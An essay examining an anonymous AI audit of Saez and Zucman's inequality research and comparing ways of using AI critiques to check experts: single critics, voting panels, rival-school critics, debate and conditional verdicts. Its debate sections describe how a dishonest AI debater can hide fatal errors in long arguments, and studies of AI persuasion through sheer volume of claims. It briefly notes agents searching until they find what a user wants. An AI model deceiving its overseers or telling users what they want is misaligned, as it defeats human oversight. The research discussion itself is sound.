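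A few moderate tendencies can produce an extreme total because they multiply. Suppose a set of papers has as many errors that overstate the headline result as errors that understate it. The auditors are three times as likely to find an overstating error, because they start by checking whether the headline is justified. The third agent is four times as likely to grade such an error as moderate or major, and three times as likely to classify it as having a clear direction. The tally would then contain 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 overstating errors for every understating one, so 97 percent of the errors in it would be overstating. These factors are invented, but none seems absurd.

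The count may also include one disagreement many times. If Saez and Zucman use the same rule for hidden income in twenty papers and the auditors object each time, the tally could gain twenty errors that are all in the same direction and not independent of each other.

A paper can overstate its claim without favouring the political left. *Real-Time Inequality* claims that its method is accurate, which the audit considers an overstatement. But the paper's pandemic estimates missed a rise in inequality, the opposite of the error that critics of Saez and Zucman would expect. Another audited paper, by Johannesen, Sæverud and Saez, studies Danish pensioners who lose benefits if their savings exceed a limit. According to the audit, they attribute a fall in savings entirely to the loss of a cash payment, although the same limit also affects a health subsidy. Exaggerating how much people cut their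 savings in response to losing the payment would, if anything, make taxes on wealth look worse.

Researchers who get a disappointing number often go back and look for a mistake, while those who get a striking one are more likely to write it up. Journals prefer striking results too. Errors that strengthen the headline result therefore survive more often than errors that weaken it, whatever the researchers' politics. Saez and Zucman may have an additional bias, since they campaign for the taxes that their research supports, but the tally isn't enough to separate this from the ordinary habits of their profession.

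Bias in the models could also contribute. Lee and colleagues found that models' errors in predicting published findings mostly leaned towards government intervention or showed little lean, which gives no reason to expect a bias against Saez and Zucman. But they tested older models, and on predicting results rather than criticising papers. The models may also have learned from published criticisms of this particular research. Auten and Splinter's articles, and many blog posts, argue in detail that Saez and Zucman overstate inequality. A model that has memorised these texts could repeat their objections, and critics seldom write about errors whose correction would help the other side.

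Finally, the request may have caused a one-sided search. The experiments with coding agents showed that an agent will often keep searching until it finds what the user asked for. The site's description of its method doesn't include the wording of the request. If the request was to find every way in which these papers overstate their case, that would explain much of the tally. The tally would be far more interesting if the agent was told to look for errors in either direction.

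### The missing comparison group

The audit would be much more informative if the same agents, with the same instructions, had also examined papers by economists who reached opposite conclusions. Auten and Splinter are obvious candidates, since they study the same incomes with the same tax data. A fair comparison would need many more papers than theirs, and the rest could come from economists who have argued that wealth taxes raise little money or that high top tax rates do serious harm.

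If 97 percent of the serious errors in their opponents' papers also overstated the authors' claims, the figure would not set Saez and Zucman apart. If the share were 70 percent, Saez and Zucman would look worse than their opponents, but the models might have been harder on them.

Planted errors could show which explanation is right, because each predicts a different combination of results. A researcher would insert coding errors into papers from both camps, half of which strengthen the paper's headline result and half of which weaken it. The errors in the two halves would have to match in size, so that an impartial auditor would catch and grade both halves alike.

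| Explanation | Share of errors that overstate claims in the opponents' papers | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman exaggerate more than other economists | Lower than 97 percent | Agents treat both halves alike |
| Economists in general exaggerate | About the same | Agents treat both halves alike |
| The audit favours errors that flatter a headline | About the same | In both camps, agents catch or upgrade more errors that strengthen the headline |
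| The models are skewed against Saez and Zucman's side | Lower than 97 percent | In both camps, agents catch or upgrade more errors that exaggerate inequality or the benefits of taxing the rich |

More than one explanation could be true, so the results would probably be mixed. The researcher should also repeat the audit, this time asking the agents for errors that make the papers' claims too weak. If they found hundreds, the original tally would be better evidence about the effect of the request than about the quality of the research.

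The comparison papers must also be as open to inspection as Saez and Zucman's. They publish their code and data, which gives an auditor far more places to find mistakes. The same audit would probably find fewer mistakes in the work of an economist who shares only a PDF, even if that work were no more accurate.

Schwartz and colleagues flagged 78 percent of economics articles, but this is only a rough baseline for the audit, which also counts doubtful assumptions and weak arguments. Neither the audit's 69 percent nor its 147 serious problems therefore shows whether Saez and Zucman are more or less careful than average. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow is open source, so anyone could run it on both camps' replication packages and compare the rates of discrepancies, although this would leave out the disputes about method.

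### What people made of it

Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, brought the audit to a wide audience on 28 October. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work, called it "extensive and thorough", and wrote that the research and the policy arguments based on it need "a radical revaluation". He expects AI to revise past research in economics and other fields in the same way, and some researchers to lose a lot of status. He had already taken a side in this dispute. In the Marginal Revolution post with Splinter's reply, he judged that Piketty, Saez and Zucman left most of their critics' points unanswered, and he objected to their phrase "inequality deniers".

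Cowen is right that the audit deserves attention, because its findings are specific enough to check, and the one about Britain holds up well. But the total number of findings isn't enough to justify a radical revaluation. That would have to start from the serious findings that people who know the data have checked and confirmed, with objections to method discussed separately. EconoTimes noted the next day that the site cited no independent review of its findings as a whole.

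Zucman replied on 29 October. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, reports that Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", a phrase that compares him to people who denied the harms of smoking. Zucman also mentioned Cowen's connection to the investor Peter Thiel. His more substantial argument was that the work's code and data are public, and that researchers around the world had scrutinised it for years and discussed comments and refinements at length at conferences and in journals.

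Zucman's argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats the audit as the first serious examination of the research. The dispute with Auten and Splinter shows how closely other economists have read it. The argument is a weaker reply to particular findings. Past scrutiny doesn't excuse a gap in a paper from July 2026, and three of the six newest papers on the audit's list are working papers from that month. The British paper is marked on its cover as not peer-reviewed. The argument is stronger for the older and more influential papers, although the error in Tirole's much-cited proof lasted four decades.

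Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, took a more hopeful view in a post called *The Coming Replication Revolution*. Kelkar quotes him as writing that the cost of independently checking research "has collapsed". Pielke had used Claude to replicate and extend a paper he published in 1999, and found that the work still needed expert judgement in places. He also insists that people who replicate research must let others replicate their own work. The anonymous auditor shared no data or code, which Pielke considers "enough to ignore the exercise".

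That rule seems right for the totals but too strict for the individual findings. Nobody outside the project can establish whether 2,035 is a reasonable count, or whether another run would produce 97 percent again. But a reader can find the conflict in the British paper by comparing two passages, even if the auditor only guessed that it was there. The auditor's anonymity makes it impossible to ask who chose these two economists and why, but readers can still check whether subtracting 10.41 from 33.9 leaves 23.9.

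Kelkar, who also works at Berkeley, is the most pessimistic of the four. He thinks AI reviewing could be very good for science if researchers use it cooperatively, but expects adversarial audits to bring an endless stream of papers and replications in which everything gets lost. He says science was already fragmented before language models, and that easier replication will make this worse unless publishing changes fundamentally. He considers the quarrel over Saez and Zucman a good example, because "nothing has been gained from it whatsoever".

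The last claim goes too far. Readers of the British paper now have a good reason to doubt its £10 billion figure that they didn't have before. But Kelkar's worry about volume is well founded. If Saez and Zucman spent half an hour on each of the 2,035 problems, answering them would take more than a thousand hours, or about six months of full-time work. An opponent could run the audit again with next year's models before they had finished.

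## Using AI critiques to check experts' claims

Suppose a minister's adviser has two days to decide whether the minister should quote the figure of 120,000 jobs lost to the steel tariff. The adviser can read a table but can't judge whether comparing regions is a sound method. Most editors and journalists are in the same position. Any of them can get an AI critique of the study within minutes, or combine several critiques in one of the ways below.

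| Design | What the user puts in | What the user gets back |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | The study, with its data and code if possible, and a request for flaws | A list of objections |
| Several models voting | The same files, or a list of objections to confirm | A count of how many models accept each objection |
| Critics from rival schools | The study and a description of each school's standards | A separate list of objections for each school |
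| Debate | A claim, which one model defends and another attacks | A transcript, from which the user decides who is right |
| Conditional verdict | The study and a request for the assumptions its conclusion needs | A set of results, each tied to an assumption |

### One critic

A single critique is fairly safe to use when its objections are easy to confirm. An adviser can see in a minute that the study's text gives 2.1 percent and its table 1.2. But if the objection is that the study uses the wrong kind of economic model, the adviser can only judge whether the argument sounds convincing, as bad arguments often do.

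Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how often GPT-4o changed people's judgments of claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half of whom were sceptical. Participants judged whether a claim was true, discussed it with the model, then judged it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. When the model argued against a participant's first answer, the participant switched in 75 percent of sessions if that answer was wrong and in 51 percent if it was right.

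Suppose that a critic who disagrees with you is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that you are as persuadable as these participants. If the critic changes your mind, the chance that it was right is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.51} \approx 0.60$$

so your change of mind is only slightly better evidence than a coin toss. An ordinary critique should be right more often, since nobody assigns its conclusion at random. But if a critic is right 90 percent of the time, the fact that you found it convincing raises that only to 93 percent.

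GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

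The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

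Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, which a user who wants a critique would not do. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. But an adviser with a two-day deadline has to decide long before then. A critique with forty objections may be convincing mainly because of their number, so the adviser should ask for the few most damaging ones, each with the passage it concerns and a way to check it.

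### Several models voting

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that accurate models often agree by chance. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). They therefore measured agreement beyond what chance would produce, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

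In a follow-up, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share $p_1$ of false claims, the second accepts a share $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 mistaken objections to tariff studies. One model accepts 100 of them and another accepts 50. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept 5. If the first model makes every error the second makes, both will accept 50, and the first model adds no protection. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both will accept about 21. Using both models still removes more than half of the better model's errors,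 but about four times as many get through as would if the errors were unrelated.

Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

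$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The nine-model panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Voting was more useful in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, where a panel of 21 AI judges outperformed every individual judge even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

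Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared errors only slightly, and each model's accuracy matters at least as much as its origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But when Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge claims, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity another way.

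These tests all have an answer key. When the objection is about method, a vote also favours the dominant school. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes something similar in the grading of Thai bar exams. On a point that the regulations left open, two of three human examiners graded one way and the third another, and none of the strongest models sided with the third. A researcher who selected AI judges for agreement with the human average would also have rejected any model that sided with the third examiner. If a ministry chose its critics this way, its advice would leave out a minority school of economists, even if nobody had decided to exclude it.

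### Critics from rival schools

The adviser can avoid overlooking the minority school by giving one critic the standards of economists who build structural economic models and another the standards of economists who compare regions. Both critics should reject the figure of 120,000, but only the first should add that the authors need an economic model of the whole country. As in the two-school tests suggested earlier, objections that both critics raise probably point to errors or gaps in reasoning, and the rest are probably objections to method.

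This works only if the critics represent the schools fairly. Models exaggerated the differences between specialists when they imitated philosophers, and they may do the same when they imitate economists. As with paired prompts, one model representing both schools can make the same mistake twice, so an objection on both lists has less support than it seems to.

The two critiques may not be equally good, either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If a language model favours regional comparisons, its case for structural economic models could be weak for reasons unrelated to that method's merits. The study used an AI judge instead of people, and the researchers consider their measure of the models' beliefs relatively weak. Still, it would be sensible for a ministry to have an economist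 from each school write the standards and approve a few sample critiques before anyone relies on the results.

### Two models debating before a human judge

In a debate, two models take opposite sides and answer each other over several rounds, and a person decides which is right. Researchers proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that exposing a false argument would be easier than defending one.

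Rahman and colleagues compared debate with the single adviser described above. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and participants could question them. Participants' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent with a single adviser. Participants with mainstream beliefs were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. They also abandoned a correct answer in 9 percent of debate sessions, compared with 23 percent of single-adviser sessions. For sceptics, debate's advantage was only 5 points, which could be due to chance.

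The comparison favours debate because one debater always argued for the correct answer, while the single adviser did so only half the time. A model free to choose its conclusion would presumably be right more often. The experiment therefore shows that an opponent protects people from a critic who may be wrong, but it does not show that debate is better than a competent critic's honest opinion.

A larger follow-up provides weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But each question had two possible answers,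 so the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and some of its gain may be a return towards that level. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, and with groups that small, the final gap of 9 points between them could easily be chance.

Combining several people's judgements after they had read the debate worked better. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Discussion added nothing to what people had learned from the debate. A newspaper could copy this method cheaply by having several editors read the same debate and vote before discussing it.

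Replacing the human judges with models is riskier. In the same study, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but gave most other AI judges no significant improvement. Voting among AI judges didn't produce a significant gain either. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In mixed panels, they gave it up more often when they were wrong, and discussion made the mixed panels of seven more accurate. Diversity may therefore help more when models discuss a claim than when they only vote on it.

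In both studies, the researchers knew which answer was right. Qualified economists disagree about whether regional comparisons are better than structural economic models, so if two language models debate that question, the winner may just be the better advocate. The adviser would learn more from a debate about a narrow claim, such as whether a 1.2 percent difference between regions implies 120,000 lost jobs nationally.

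### Arguments too long to check

Debate can fail even on questions with a definite answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The opponent knew that the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

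Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge can learn that factoring is hard. They found no such warning sign in the physics problems.

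A dishonest debater can produce these arguments without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being false if the conclusion is false, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on through many steps. Eventually the argument contains enough false claims to support almost anything. An honest argument can be just as long, and a single error could ruin it too. In both cases, the judge hears one side say that every step looks fine and the other say there must be a mistake somewhere.

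Checking a random sample of an argument's steps is reassuring only if the conclusion would survive a dozen or so errors. If an adviser checks 20 of 100 steps and all 20 are correct, the adviser can be fairly confident that no more than about a dozen of the 100 are wrong. But if a single wrong step would overturn the conclusion, the adviser has only a 20 percent chance of finding it. Large DSGE models, which rely on dozens of assumed numbers, may often be this fragile, and so may a critic's long rebuttal of one.

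*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability of being true. The first model must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it can't find one, it loses, so a long argument that nobody can assess no longer wins by default. However, the method also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion changes when the probabilities change slightly.

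Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions, but they don't test it with real debaters. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error that three of the co-authors found in the main theorem of an earlier version. The adviser can use the underlying principle without the mathematics. If neither side can find a flaw in a long and delicate argument, the adviser shouldn't count that in the argument's favour.

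### Conditional verdicts

In a conditional verdict, the model leaves a disputed assumption open and works out what follows from different versions of it. For the tariff study, the missing piece is what the tariff did to employment in the less exposed regions. Call this effect *x* percent. Employment in the exposed regions then changed by *x* − 1.2 percent. Each group has ten million workers, so 1 percent is 100,000 jobs, and the national change is

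$$100{,}000\,x + 100{,}000\,(x - 1.2) = 200{,}000\,x - 120{,}000$$

| If the tariff's effect on employment in the less exposed regions was | the national effect was |
|---|---|
| zero | 120,000 jobs lost |
| a rise of 0.3 percent | 60,000 jobs lost |
| a rise of 0.6 percent | no change |
| a fall of 1 percent | 320,000 jobs lost |

The adviser still doesn't know *x*, but can now ask economists from either school a specific question. An economist who builds structural models could calculate an answer and explain which numbers it depends on, while one who compares regions might reply that the study can't show what *x* is. From either reply, the adviser would learn that the minister shouldn't present 120,000 as a finding.

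The minister could still say that the tariff reduced employment by 1.2 percent in exposed regions relative to the others. But that claim is true only if the two groups would have fared equally well without the tariff. If the exposed regions would have fallen behind by 0.5 percent anyway, the tariff accounts for only 0.7 percent, and the loss in the first row of the table falls to 70,000.

Every line of the verdict could be true and the whole still misleading if the language model mentions only that the data must be accurate and leaves out the effect on other regions. A long list of assumptions can also mislead, because each one can look safe when the conclusion isn't. If a conclusion needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95 percent likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 60 percent. The language model can also make a mistake in working out the consequences. Anyone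 can check the table above with a calculator, but for a DSGE model the adviser would need somebody to run the code.

Conditional verdicts look like the best design for readers who can't judge the method, because these readers don't have to decide which school is right. However, no experiment described here has compared conditional verdicts with the other designs. Critics from rival schools could supply the assumptions, so that one model's preferences would be less likely to determine the list.

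### Should AI replace economic advisers?

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI could already do much of the work of writing a government's economic analysis. In October 2026, he launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and commentary that he produced mostly with Claude and cross-checked with OpenAI's Codex. Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that Furman would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of the Council's staff. Furman also said that work checked by AI fact-checking agents is "completely reliable", although still less creative than the best people's work.

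Several former officials object in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026). Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under President Biden, argues that its work is highly tailored to each situation and depends on gauging the people in the room. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, points out that junior staff go on to run economic institutions. Casey Mulligan, who served on the Council in Trump's first term, disagrees that AI means fewer economists. When he built AI tools at two federal offices, demand for analysis grew, so the offices needed more economists.

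On 1 November, Furman (2026) wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that he regretted choosing such a provocative example, but he defended the claim. He estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council's staff of 35 did when he ran it, and that AI could do 95 percent of his earlier job there as a junior economist. The remaining staff would talk often with outside economists, who would challenge their ideas.

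According to 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese news report on Sahm's article for Bloomberg, she thinks the most important part of the Council's mission is stopping bad ideas, which people point out and AI models tend not to. Her example is the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs while on the Council's staff in the 1960s. She adds that economists on leave from universities find it easier than political appointees to say no. But she accepts AI as an extra check, since the Council is always short of time.

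Furman's view of factual reliability fits the recent progress on checkable errors, but "completely reliable" is too strong when a model checks another that shares its mistakes. Sahm's description of AI is also too sweeping, because current models readily find faults when asked. Her stronger point is about who requests the critique. A staff economist can object to a plan that nobody wanted reviewed, whereas an AI critique usually has to be requested by someone, who may prefer a gentle one. A government could partly address this by requiring a critique of every major proposal, with fixed instructions that the proposal's supporters can't edit.

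The need for such checks will grow as research takes less work to produce. Furman (2026), in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, discusses a system he built that writes a full paper on a given topic and has its own AI referees review it. The system produced 90 pages in three hours from one sentence about Britain's minimum wage. His host, Scott Wallsten, asked how anybody will decide what to believe when every side can produce competent-looking studies overnight. The system's own referees are a weak answer, because they may well miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the paper.

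### What journals and conferences allow

Many research institutions have been cautious about AI reviews. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told reviewers to get a journal's permission before using AI, and warned that confidentiality may rule out uploading a manuscript. The same year, the US National Institutes of Health barred grant reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques. Even so, more than half of researchers in one survey said they used AI tools while reviewing (cited in Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

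Computer science conferences have moved faster, partly because they receive so many papers. NeurIPS tested an AI assistant for authors' checklists in 2024, and ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their reviews in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger step by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to them.

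The system examined each paper in five stages. It could run code in the stage on correctness and search the web in the stage on significance. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Another automatic step checked for problems such as revealing an author's identity, and people inspected its most serious warnings. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

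In 5,834 survey responses, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. About half of the reviewers and chairs who responded thought the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. People chose whether to respond, so the survey may not represent everyone involved.

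Verma's own research supports the decision to leave out recommendations. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two thirds. One of those two was GPT-5, the model used for the AAAI reviews. These models are no longer current, and Verma's prompts set no target acceptance rate. A model that accepts too many papers can still find real errors in them, so a conference or a minister's adviser could reasonably use its objections and ignore its verdict.

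### Who answers for a wrong critique

A language model can't apologise, lose its job or pay damages, so a person or organisation has to answer for its mistakes. Similarly, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors doesn't accept chatbots as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy.

Most of the responsibility should fall on whoever publishes a critique or acts on it. If a newspaper relies on an AI critique to report that an economist miscounted jobs, and the AI had misread a table, the newspaper should publish a correction. An editor who rejects a paper because of an AI objection should be as responsible for the decision as if a human referee had raised it. Checking should not be left to readers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that audiences are so bad at spotting false claims that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the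 systems. A company that sells a reviewing tool should therefore publish how often the errors it reports are false alarms, and be held to any promises it makes about accuracy.

An adviser who can't judge a method can't honestly vouch for an objection to it, but can confirm the arithmetic and tell the minister which objections only one school accepts. Asking the study's authors for a reply before anyone publishes the critique would catch many misreadings with little effort. Whoever releases a critique should also keep the request, the name of the model and the full output, so that others can see whether somebody asked for a hostile review or left out inconvenient findings. The audit of Saez and Zucman came without its data or its author's name, so they have nobody to ask for a correction.
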